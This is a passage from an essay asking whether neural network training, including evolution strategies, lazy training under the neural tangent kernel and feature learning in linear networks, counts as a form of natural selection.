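*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses this connection to describe natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods with one formula. The main part of the formula is a matrix multiplied by a list of slopes. In a population, the matrix contains the variances and covariances of the parameters, and the slopes describe how fitness changes with each parameter. If the population has no variation in some direction, selection can't move it that way, however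 steep the slope.

As the population narrows towards a single point, the slopes become gradients. The covariance matrix shrinks to zero, so something else has to set the step size. In plain gradient descent, this is the learning rate, which the engineer chooses. Frank calls his formula a "notational partition of change", and points out that the slopes and the matrix can come either from changing frequencies or from some other property of the system. We therefore can't tell from the formula which of these happened.

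The full Price equation is more helpful here, because it has a second term:

Δ(mean θ) = [Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)] / (mean w).

The covariance measures the effect of changing how common the members are while their traits stay the same. E(wΔθ) accounts for changes in the traits themselves, averaging how much θ changes between each parent and its offspring, or within each member that persists, weighted by fitness.

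If a hundred networks each take one gradient step and the engineer keeps them all, every network has the same fitness, so the covariance term of the Price equation is zero and the second term accounts for all the improvement. The covariance is also always zero in a population of one. The division between the two terms is close to Sober's distinction between selectional and developmental explanation, and on this accounting, ordinary training is entirely developmental at the level of whole networks.

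Frank also describes stochastic gradient descent as a "quasi-population" method, because each step averages the gradients from several examples. But this population consists of gradients rather than competing networks.

### Mutating one network

One form of selection needs only one network at a time. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) study it in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure mutates the network by adding a small random number to every parameter, then measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, the procedure keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by ΔL, the procedure keeps the mutation with probability exp(−βΔL) and otherwise restores the old network.

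They prove that for very small mutations of variance σ², this amounts to gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus noise. The rate is half that of the Price example because the procedure accepts every improvement, whatever its size, so only rejecting harmful mutations pushes the network downhill. If β is infinite, the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, and the average step has the same length however steep the slope is.

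Whitelam and colleagues tested the infinite case on a network with 90 parameters that had to learn one cycle of a sine wave. Gradient descent ran for a million steps and each mutating network for ten million. Individual mutating runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, while the average of a thousand runs followed it closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. A deeper network with 7,489 parameters gave a similar result. With larger mutations the two methods no longer matched, but the networks could still learn until the mutations became too large.

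The proof concerns a much simpler process than evolution in nature. To get a gradient step from natural selection in this way, we need at least the following:

- a fitness function that doesn't change as the population changes;
- a genome of fixed length whose values vary continuously;
- mutations that are tiny and equally likely in every direction;
- competition between only one or two individuals at a time, without sexual reproduction.

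Real genomes consist of discrete letters, and fitness often depends on the rest of the population. For example, producing sons is an advantage only when males are rare. The condition on population size is the easiest to relax. The population can be larger if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one occurs. Sexual reproduction can also help by eventually combining all the successful mutations, provided the population never splits into species.

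Even if all these conditions hold, selection and stochastic gradient descent have different noise. Mutation keeps disturbing every parameter equally, including in a network that already fits its data perfectly. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from differences between examples, and it vanishes if the network gets every example exactly right. Selection could still count as another noisy gradient method, since engineers already use many versions of gradient descent with different noise and step-size rules. That seems reasonable if we only want to know where the parameters tend to go, but it is less helpful for explaining why a particular network has a particular part.

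### An average that no network follows

The earlier network with two weights, y = w₁ · w₂ · x, shows how far a population's average weights can be from those of its members. The input and the correct output are both 1. Suppose a population of these networks starts in a narrow, symmetrical cloud around (0, 0). Selection favors networks whose weights have the same sign, because their product is then positive. With enough mutation and selection, half the networks could end up near (1, 1) and half near (−1, −1). All of them would then give almost the right answer, but their average weights would still be near (0, 0).

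The average would still be (0, 0), where the output is 0 and the loss is ½. Gradient descent starting at (0, 0) would also stay there, because the gradient is zero. The average would follow exactly the same path as gradient descent, even though every network in the population had learned the task and the network trained by gradient descent had learned nothing.

The two groups are a little like separate species. An offspring that took w₁ from a parent in one group and w₂ from a parent in the other would be (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so it would output −1, with a loss of 2. Sexual reproduction can therefore restore the match with gradient descent only if it keeps the population from splitting.

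The same caution applies when the population doesn't split. In one of Whitelam and colleagues' experiments with a finite β, the average of a thousand runs looked like gradient descent, but single runs looked very little like it. Each network was produced by its own run and unaffected by the other 999, so to explain a mechanism in one of them, we would have to say which mutations occurred in that run and why the test kept them.

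A different test would have kept different mutations in the same network, so for Sober's question, a single mutating network is like the lottery ticket that the player keeps. When selection instead copies some networks and deletes others, we have the same problem as with Ann.

### The cost of not knowing the direction

In a network with a million parameters, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. The cosine between them has a typical size of √(2/(π × 1,000,000)), or about 0.0008, where 1 would mean they point the same way. A small random step therefore typically changes the loss by about 0.08 per cent as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half of these random steps increase the loss.

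If we keep only the random steps that reduce the loss, we need about 2,500 attempts to get as far downhill as one gradient step. About 1,250 of these would succeed, and together they would also move the network about 35 step lengths sideways. Trying more directions before each move doesn't help much, because the best of a thousand random directions has a cosine of only about 0.003 with the downhill direction. A backward pass finds the gradient using roughly as much computation as two forward passes.

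This is a serious obstacle to explaining how large networks learn by blind variation. But it concerns how quickly random changes lower the loss, and a network that starts with good weights may need to move very little in the direction that lowers the loss to learn a task.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy perturbs a network's parameters at random, scores the resulting variants, and moves towards the better ones. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept whichever was better. Modern versions usually use the variants' scores to update the parameters, then discard all the variants.

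Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion of them. Each round made 30 variants by adding random noise εᵢ to the model and scored their answers. The update was

θ → θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where N is the number of variants, α sets the step size, and Zᵢ is variant i's score in standard deviations above or below the average. The task was an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For example, the model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, and 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 would be correct. One model with three billion parameters improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best of the gradient-based reinforcement learning runs reached 32.5.

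Earlier evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with only millions of parameters, so we need to explain how 30 variants can be enough for networks with billions.

Suppose the parent scores 60 and two variants, A and B, score 50 and 40. Their average is 45, so A has a Z of +1 and B a Z of −1. The update moves the parent towards A and away from B, even though both are worse than the parent. Neither variant survives, and the new model is not a copy of either.

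*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that for much of training, a parent network can keep improving even when almost none of its variants beat it. In a model with seven billion parameters trained on small Sudoku puzzles, many variants beat the parent at first, but the parent kept improving after almost none did. The same happened in an image-recognition network with 60,000 parameters that started from random values. The 1965 method would have rejected nearly all of these later variants and made very little progress.

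They explain that in a space with so many dimensions, all random perturbations have almost the same length. Moving that far in any direction damages the model by a similar amount, so the differences between the scores still contain information about the slope. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 directions with both small and large perturbations. Directions that scored well at one size tended to score well at the other, although the correlation weakened as the difference in size grew.

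Two further experiments count against the idea that the method works by finding good variants. In the first, much smaller perturbations produced more variants that beat the parent, but training went worse because random irregularities in the scores obscured the slope. In the second, each update followed only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the usual step size. The model improved, but much less than when each update combined all 30.

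The update therefore looks more like a rough measurement of the gradient than like the survival of the fittest variants. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) supports this with a proof that the update approaches the gradient if the perturbations shrink quickly enough as the number of parameters grows. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) study a version of the method that needs less computation. They show that, for a quadratic objective, its average update recovers the gradient exactly, whatever the size of the perturbations.

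But any single measurement is very noisy. According to Dailey and colleagues' model, with seven billion parameters and 30 variants, each unit of movement along the gradient comes with about 15,000 units of movement in irrelevant directions. Combining the variants keeps the movement along the gradient and reduces the irrelevant movement by a factor of √30. The irrelevant movement that remains does little harm because most directions barely affect the task.

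If the method depended on a good variant turning up among many, it should fail with very small populations. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with two variants per round after they stopped dividing the scores by their standard deviation, though they don't claim that two are always enough. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with 8 or 16 variants per round but kept improving with 32 or 64.

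### The same score by a different route

If an evolution strategy roughly follows the gradient, we might expect it to produce much the same network as gradient descent. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the two on a four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, as the gradient-based method. On Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 78.6 per cent after 300 rounds and GRPO reached 74.5, a much smaller gap than in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The scores on three other tasks were also fairly close.

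When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy moved its parameters about 90 to 110 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. The evolution strategy changed nearly every parameter noticeably, while GRPO left about 88 per cent of them almost untouched. The two overall changes were nearly at right angles to each other. Under the evolution strategy, the squared distance travelled grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as it would in a random walk.

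Two networks can reach the same score through very different histories and may still do the task with the same circuits. Hoy and colleagues found that models on the straight line between the two solutions also performed well, and much of the extra movement may be noise that doesn't affect the relevant computation. We would have to examine the circuits to find out whether they differ.

The noise can be harmful. After training on all four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under the evolution strategy, but risen to 78.3 under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports forgetting, and suggests that the large changes to so many parameters may be responsible.

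### Keeping the best variants

Some methods do select among networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) make random variants of a trained language model, test them on a task, and keep the best, often 50 of them. They never update these variants. Each one answers a new question, and the method returns the most common answer. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat standard methods, including GRPO and evolution strategies, though using 50 models takes much more computation per answer.

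Gan and Isola's explanation is that large trained models have many useful variants nearby. In models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, a larger proportion of random variants improved on the original as model size increased. The variants were also specialized, so one that was better at arithmetic might be worse at chemistry. This fits with what Dailey and colleagues saw early in their runs, before they ran out of better variants.

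Random guessing works here only because of the earlier training. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without training, small random changes to the network barely affected its predictions. After training on several kinds of curve, randomly changed copies of the network continued a test line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. After training on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so selecting among copies could improve the prediction very little.

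As with Sober's classroom, the test explains why the final group contains variants that are good at arithmetic, but not how any of them became good at it. For that, we need the original training and the random change that produced each variant. (Gan and Isola also note that some of the gain comes from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.)

### Selecting starting points

The methods described so far use either selection or gradient descent in each round. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) combines them in a way that is closer to biology. Each network in a generation starts with its own initial weights and trains briefly by gradient descent. The networks that perform best after training become parents. Their offspring inherit the parents' initial weights, with some random noise added, but nothing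 that the parents learned.

The evolved networks were no better at the task itself. When balancing a pole, they kept it up for an average of 5.3 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 6.9 for a random network. But on a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, they learned much faster. A random network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required standard, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

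In the public reviews of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, one reviewer asks how much of this was due to selection and proposes a comparison with a network that alternates between brief training and random noise. But that network would keep what it had learned, so a cleaner comparison would choose the parents at random and leave everything else the same. Adding noise for 4,000 generations might make the initial weights larger, which could speed up learning without any selection. For example, the network with two weights learns much faster when they start at 0.5 than at 0.01.

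Another reviewer points out that similar methods already existed and suspects that the results depend heavily on how much training each generation gets. The experiment is still a useful model of how the two kinds of explanation can be combined. If selection did cause the improvement, then selection explains why networks that learn quickly became common, while gradient descent explains how each network learned about plants and animals.

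An evolved network has ancestors, unlike a network trained from random values, so their history may help explain how an ability first arose. But Sober's argument applies again if we ask why this network learned in 148 passes rather than 1,597, because different selection would probably have produced a different network.

### Choosing which network to release

Developers also select among trained networks. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks on the same data from different random starting points, and only three form a circuit that carries digits correctly when adding. The developer tests all 20 on long sums and releases one of those three.

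One meaning of the question "Why does the released network have the circuit?" is "Why did the developer release a network with the circuit rather than one without it?" The test explains this choice, provided that the circuit improved the score. If the test had contained only spelling questions, the developer might have released a network without the circuit, or released number 7 only by luck.

The number of networks trained also matters. If each training run has a 15 per cent chance of producing the circuit, a developer who trains one network probably won't get it, while one who trains 20 has about a 96 per cent chance of getting it. Training more networks therefore helps explain why there was a suitable one to release, but it doesn't make the circuit more likely to form in a particular run.

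The question can also mean "Why does number 7 have the circuit rather than lacking it?" The test doesn't explain that, because number 7 already had the circuit before the test. Its starting values, data and updates explain the circuit, and it would have formed the same one if the other 19 networks had never existed. If the developer now trains number 7 further, the decision to choose it may help explain what it learns next.

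## Lazy training and the reweighting of fixed features

Selection among finished networks doesn't show whether training selects anything inside each one. The strongest candidate for selection within a network is lazy training, in which the network fits its data while its parameters hardly change. Its features stay nearly the same, and training seems only to change how much each one contributes to the output.

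### Learning without moving far

Take the network with two weights again. Multiply its output by a number α and subtract its starting output, so that it begins at 0:

f = α(w₁w₂ − 0.25)x.

Both weights start at 0.5, and x and the correct output are both 1. If α is 1, each weight has to rise to 1.118 to give the right answer. If α is 100, each has to rise only to 0.510, a change of 2 per cent.

When the parameters move so little, a linear approximation describes the network well:

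f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the initialisation, and ∇f lists the slope of the output (not the loss) with respect to each parameter. The approximation takes the starting output and adds, for each parameter, its starting slope times the distance it has moved. In the example both slopes are 0.5α, so the approximation predicts that each weight has to move by 1/α. Moving the weights that far gives an output of 1.01 when α = 100, which is nearly right, but 2 when α = 1, which is double the correct answer.

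Any network stays close to this approximation for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, reserve the term "lazy training" for cases where it stays close until training stops. For squared loss, they show that this happens if

‖f₀ − y*‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. The three quantities are the distance from the starting output to the correct one, the curvature of the output as the parameters change, and its slope. For the two-weight network, the result is 2/α.

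Very wide networks are often lazy for the same reason. Suppose a network adds up n paths, each with two weights that start at 1 or −1 at random, and divides the sum by √n. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent has to move every weight by about 1/(2√n). That is 0.5 for a single path but 0.005 for 10,000 paths, because 20,000 changes all push the output the same way. If the network divides the sum by n instead, every weight has to move by about 0.5 however many paths there are. So width alone doesn't make a network lazy, and Chizat and colleagues attribute laziness to the scale of the output.

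### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described what such a network learns by comparing its slopes on different inputs. In the linear approximation, their kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

Suppose the output on x′ is too high by e. Under squared loss, one gradient step on that example moves the parameters by −ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), which changes the output on x by −ηeK(x, x′). The kernel therefore measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another.

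With many training examples, K is a matrix, and each step changes the list of errors from e to e − ηKe. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only scales, by a factor λ. Such a pattern keeps its shape and shrinks as exp(−ηλt) over t small steps. With η = 0.1, after 100 steps a pattern with λ = 1 falls to 0.005 per cent of its original size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 90 per cent.

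Suppose two photographs have kernel values of 0.505 for each with itself and 0.495 for the pair. An error they share has λ = 1, and a difference between their errors has λ = 0.01. If the correct outputs are 1 and 0 and the network starts by outputting 0 for both, its outputs after 100 steps are about 0.55 and 0.45. Their average is correct, but they differ by only about 0.1 because the network's starting slopes were nearly the same for both photographs. Removing 99 per cent of the remaining error would take about another 4,600 steps.

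Jacot and colleagues found a similar gap with 512 images of handwritten digits. The largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a pattern that was almost the same for every image. The next largest was 0.00108, so the network would learn the second pattern about 42 times more slowly than the first.

Jacot and colleagues also proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the particular random values of the initial parameters and stays fixed during training. It then depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity (the function each neuron applies to its input) and the variance of the initial parameters. Each hidden neuron changes less as width grows, though they note that the small changes together still matter. Later work concluded that the hidden neurons of infinitely wide lazy networks do not change at all, but St-Arnaud (2025) disputes this in *Revisiting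 the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

In a lazy network, every pattern of error shrinks exponentially, so the loss falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. The earlier network whose weights both began at 0.01 was not lazy, because its loss barely fell at first and then dropped much faster.

### What laziness cost image classifiers

Chizat and colleagues tested whether practical networks learn this way, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the output of VGG-11, a common image-recognition network, by factors from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped as the factor grew and then levelled off. To check that the networks had become lazy, they counted the hidden neurons that were active on the same images before and after training.

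They then trained wider networks, hoping to improve the lazy versions. Every hidden neuron they checked in these networks responded to the same images after training as before.

| Method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
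| Linear method with fixed random features | not given | 84.2% |

The lazy networks did badly even on the training images, although they had more than enough parameters to fit that data. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the kernel of the ordinary-width VGG-11. A few of its eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the others, so most patterns of error shrank very slowly. The kernel had the same problem on images of random pixels, which suggests the architecture was responsible.

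Some of the lost accuracy is therefore due to slow learning rather than useless features. Another group had reached 77.4 per cent with a linearised network designed to avoid the problem. The method in the last row did fairly well, at 84.2 per cent, without changing its features, but ordinary training still did better.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found more support for the linear approximation, which closely matched real networks of practical size, including a wide residual network for images. The two sets of results are compatible because Lee and colleagues showed that practical networks can train lazily when the learning rate is small enough, while Chizat and colleagues claimed only that the best-performing networks are far from lazy.

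### When the approximation holds

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a computer-checkable proof of lazy training for two-layer networks under squared loss. The proof has to show both that small weight changes keep the kernel stable and that a stable kernel keeps the weight changes small. For 16 training examples, it guarantees this only for networks with at least 2.5 quadrillion neurons. Smaller networks may well be lazy too, as Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest.

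Whether training stays lazy also depends on the loss. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct class. To give that class a probability of exactly 1, the network would need an infinite output, so its parameters never stop moving. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that if training continues forever, the kernel doesn't stay near its theoretical value, however wide the network is. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, find that wide networks become lazy again with either of two changes: penalizing the parameters' distance from their starting values, or giving every class some probability in the training targets, such as 0.98 for the right answer and the remaining 0.02 split among the others.

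A network can also be lazy for only part of its training. In grokking, a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) draws on accounts that explain this delay as a late move from lazy training to the rich regime, where the features themselves change. Noise can also cause such a move. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that in one simple kind of network, random errors in the training labels drive the neurons out of the lazy regime.

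Feature learning can also come before lazy training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten training examples while training a vision transformer for 800 epochs (passes through the data). The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and hardly at all after about 200. Most of the run may therefore have been close to lazy, reweighting features that earlier training had changed. The same may be true of fine-tuning language models, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes as possibly near-linear.

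*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that we should perhaps describe individual directions of the kernel, rather than whole networks, as lazy or not. If so, a single network could reweight some features while building others.

### Is reweighting a kind of selection?

One can easily argue that lazy training is selection. In the linear approximation, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each parameter at initialization is a feature, a function of the input that exists before training. Training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output. Sober's selectional explanations likewise take the traits of a population's members as given, and the changing weights on the features seem to fit Price's broad definition of selection.

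The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks, called "winning tickets", whose lucky starting values let them learn well. The online post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* places these winning tickets in the "tangent space", the set of functions that the linear approximation can produce. According to the post, today's networks are probably too small to contain a circuit that recognizes dogs by chance, so training is unlikely to work by simply finding one.

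However, the weights in lazy training behave differently from the numbers in a population. The weight on each feature is the distance its parameter has moved, so every weight starts at zero. These weights can still grow, whereas in the models of reward learning described earlier, an action with probability zero stays at zero because its growth depends on how common it already is. Two features with the same slope on every example gain the same weight at each step, even if one already has a weight of 5 and the other has a weight of zero.

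The weights can also be negative, unlike the number of individuals in a population. Nothing is copied, and a feature with almost no weight remains available for later training. The features interact through the shared error, which is part of what Garson requires, but lazy training doesn't retain some of them at the expense of others.

Ordinary regression is a closer match. Suppose we predict exam scores from hours of study and missed classes, and the best formula adds 5 points for each hour and subtracts 2 for each missed class. Both variables are still in the formula, with weights determined by the data, so we wouldn't say that one had survived and the other had died out. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training only the last layer of a random network under squared loss is exactly this kind of regression. Fully lazy training uses a richer set of features, but they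 are still fixed.

Regression can involve selection in the usual sense if someone drops the variables that don't help. When Chizat and colleagues use the phrase "feature selection" for neural networks, they attribute it to networks that are not trained lazily.

Another problem is that the function a lazy network finally computes is a sum of its features and may resemble none of them, whereas everyone in Sober's classroom had been a candidate for admission. The tangent-space version avoids this by counting every possible sum as a ticket, which makes the learned function a candidate from the start. But if the network can fit any labels, a function that calls every dog in the training set a cat was also a candidate. So being a candidate can't explain why training arrived at the learned function instead of that one.

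Even if we call lazy training selection, it is single-step selection in Neander's sense, because no step changes which features are available to the next. Taking more steps therefore doesn't make the process more creative, just as adding sieves to a tube doesn't make sieving more creative. Under squared loss we don't need to take the steps, because Lee and colleagues give a formula that calculates the linearised network's outputs at any time from its initial outputs and slopes.

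### What the initialisation and the data each explain

Suppose a lazy network classifies a photograph as a dog rather than a cat. The labels in its training data help explain this, because different labels could have trained the same network to give the opposite answer. But if one of its hidden neurons responds to vertical edges rather than horizontal ones, that is because it already did so before training.

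The order in which the network learns things depends on both the network and its training data. The architecture and initialisation determine how similar any two images are according to the kernel, and the choice of training images determines which similarities matter. The labels then determine how much error there is in each pattern. In the example with two photographs, the labels required the network to tell them apart, and it was slow to do so because of its starting slopes.

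The initialisation also affects the network's outputs on new inputs. Jacot and colleagues show that under squared loss, the final function of an infinitely wide network has two parts. One depends on the kernel and the training data, and the other is left over from the network's random initial output. Training removes this second part only on the training examples, so two networks with the same data and kernel can give different outputs on new inputs even when they agree on every training example.

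Fixed features can also make it harder to generalize. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared lazy and rich networks on a version of XOR, a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions is true. The training data left out one region of inputs. Only the rich networks gave the right answers there, while the lazy ones relied on internal representations set at initialisation.

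If a transformer were lazy throughout training, each attention head would attend to almost the same tokens at the end as at the start. A head could pass Olsson and colleagues' test for an induction head only if its random starting values already made it attend, or almost attend, to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Reweighting is therefore a poor explanation of how two random heads come to form an induction circuit, though it may explain how a wide network fits a set of labels.

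## Feature learning and the building of new features

In the rich regime, also called feature learning, training changes the internal features substantially. In the simplest models of this regime, the features grow in a way that looks more like selection than anything in lazy training does, so we can't simply equate lazy training with selection and feature learning with construction.

### What changes when features move

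In the network y = w₁w₂x, the slope of the output is w₂x for the first weight and w₁x for the second. The kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (w₁² + w₂²)xx′.

If x and the correct output are both 1, training raises both weights from 0.5 to 1, and the kernel rises from 0.5 to 2. In the lazy version, with the output multiplied by 100, each weight rises by only 2 per cent, so the kernel rises by only 4 per cent.

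With a single input, a larger kernel just makes learning faster, but with two inputs the kernel can also change shape. Suppose y = w₁w₂x₁ + w₃w₄x₂, all four weights start at 0.5, and the correct output is always x₁. Training raises w₁ and w₂ to 1 and shrinks w₃ and w₄ towards zero. The kernel depends equally on both inputs at first, but almost entirely on x₁ by the end. If the task then changes, the network will learn a new rule about x₁ much faster than a new rule about x₂.

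Training one layer also changes what the others have to learn. The second weight's input, w₁x, doubles during training. In a deep network, every layer after the first trains on signals that earlier layers are still changing. The second head of an induction circuit presumably learns to match records while an earlier layer is still learning to write them.

### One distinction at a time

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for this process in a linear network with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the hidden layer affects only how the network learns.

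Suppose the network has to learn the properties of canaries, salmon, oaks and roses. Canaries and salmon share many properties that oaks and roses lack. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns called modes, each with a strength s. One mode might distinguish animals from plants, and a weaker one might distinguish canaries from salmon.

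For each mode, let a be the strength of its connection into the hidden layer and b the strength of its connection out. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. The network's version of the mode then has strength u = ab, which changes according to

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The factor s − u is the remaining error, and a² + b² is the mode's part of the kernel. In lazy training a² + b² hardly changes, so modes that start with equal weights all approach their targets at the same rate. If the weights start small and balanced, with a = b, then a² + b² is 2u, and the equation becomes

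τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Now the more of a mode the network has learned, the larger the first factor becomes. A mode that starts at 0.01 reaches half its final strength after (τ/2s) ln(s/0.01 − 1). A network with no hidden layer, by contrast, learns strong and weak modes in almost the same time:

| Mode | Strength s | Time to half strength, one hidden layer | Time to half strength, no hidden layer |
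|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 2 | 1.32τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary or salmon | 0.5 | 3.89τ | 0.67τ |

When the network with a hidden layer has half learned to tell animals from plants, the mode that separates canaries from salmon is at only 7 per cent of its final strength. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), linear networks reproduce several patterns in how children's concepts develop, including this progression from broad distinctions to finer ones.

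Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties, generated from a five-level family tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation even for networks with small random weights, whose modes did not start out separate. A nonlinear network followed similar curves on the same task, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach by building a theory of one kind of nonlinear network out of linear modules.

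### A gene's equation with and without rivals

Let p = u/s, the fraction of a mode that the network has learned. The balanced equation becomes

τ dp/dt = 2sp(1 − p).

This is the same logistic equation that Arthur uses for the spread of long beaks among finches, with 2s/τ in place of the fitness advantage. Both curves start slowly, steepen and level off.

The same equation describes the finches and the network, but that doesn't mean the same explanation applies to both. For the finches, 1 − p is the proportion of birds with short beaks, and long beaks spread more slowly towards the end because there are few short-beaked birds left to replace. For the network, 1 − p is the fraction of the mode still to be learned, and nothing becomes rarer as the mode grows. Removing every short-beaked finch would make p jump to 1, whereas removing the canary–salmon mode wouldn't change how the animal–plant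 mode grows.

The modes are independent only because each starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. In general, Saxe and colleagues find, different modes push each other apart, and a hidden layer with N neurons ends up with only the N strongest. If two balanced modes have to share one neuron, their equations become

τ du₁/dt = 2u₁(s₁ − u₁ − u₂)
τ du₂/dt = 2u₂(s₂ − u₁ − u₂).

Let p now be the first mode's share of u₁ + u₂. It changes at the rate 2(s₁ − s₂)p(1 − p)/τ, and this time 1 − p is the share of a competing mode. If the canary–salmon mode has reached 0.49 when the animal–plant mode is still at 0.01, the animal–plant mode catches up after about 1.30τ and then displaces the other almost completely.

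Garson would have good reason to call this selection, since one mode persists by displacing the other. The two cases have the same equation and learning rule, and differ only in whether there are enough neurons for all the modes.

### Compound growth

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied an even simpler model. It predicts the output by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results, as in ordinary regression, but each coefficient is the difference between two squared weights:

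βᵢ = wᵢ₊² − wᵢ₋².

All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and a correct output of 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 will fit it. Woodworth and colleagues' solution determines which ones gradient descent finds:

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
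| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Large starting weights lead to the lazy solution, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4, which has the smallest sum of squares. Small starting weights lead towards coefficients of 1 and 0, which have the smallest sum of absolute values. Solutions like this are sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero or nearly zero.

This happens because each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size. The first input is twice as large as the second, so w₁₊² grows at twice the rate of w₂₊². With α = 0.01, w₁₊² has to grow about 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 1. In the same time, w₂₊² grows only 100-fold, to 0.01. By then no error is left, so both stop growing. With α = 1, w₁₊² grows by only 48 per cent and w₂₊² by 22 per cent, which isn't enough for the first to pull far ahead.

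The two coefficients grow much like two strains of bacteria that share a limited supply of broth, with one dividing twice as fast as the other. The error corresponds to the broth, since it sustains the growth of both coefficients and runs out before the slower one grows much. A head start matters less as α shrinks, just as a fitter strain eventually overtakes a more common one. Growth does not compound in this way in lazy training.

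The rule of proportional growth holds for every α, but it makes a large difference only when weights have to grow by a large factor. The sparse solution is valuable when only a few inputs matter, because the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to that number, as it does for the lazy solution. Its disadvantage is that small weights take a long time to grow.

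The inputs in this model never change. Even in its richest regime, training only changes which inputs the model uses. The model learns features in the technical sense, because its kernel changes, but it doesn't build new features.

### Growth from nothing

Proportional growth can't start from zero, so it can't give a network a feature that was completely absent. But gradient descent produces proportional growth only if the weights along each path start out balanced. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the two weights on a path start with equal magnitudes, they keep equal magnitudes and never change sign. In an earlier example, a path could turn from harmful to helpful because its weights, 0.1 and −0.05, had unequal magnitudes.

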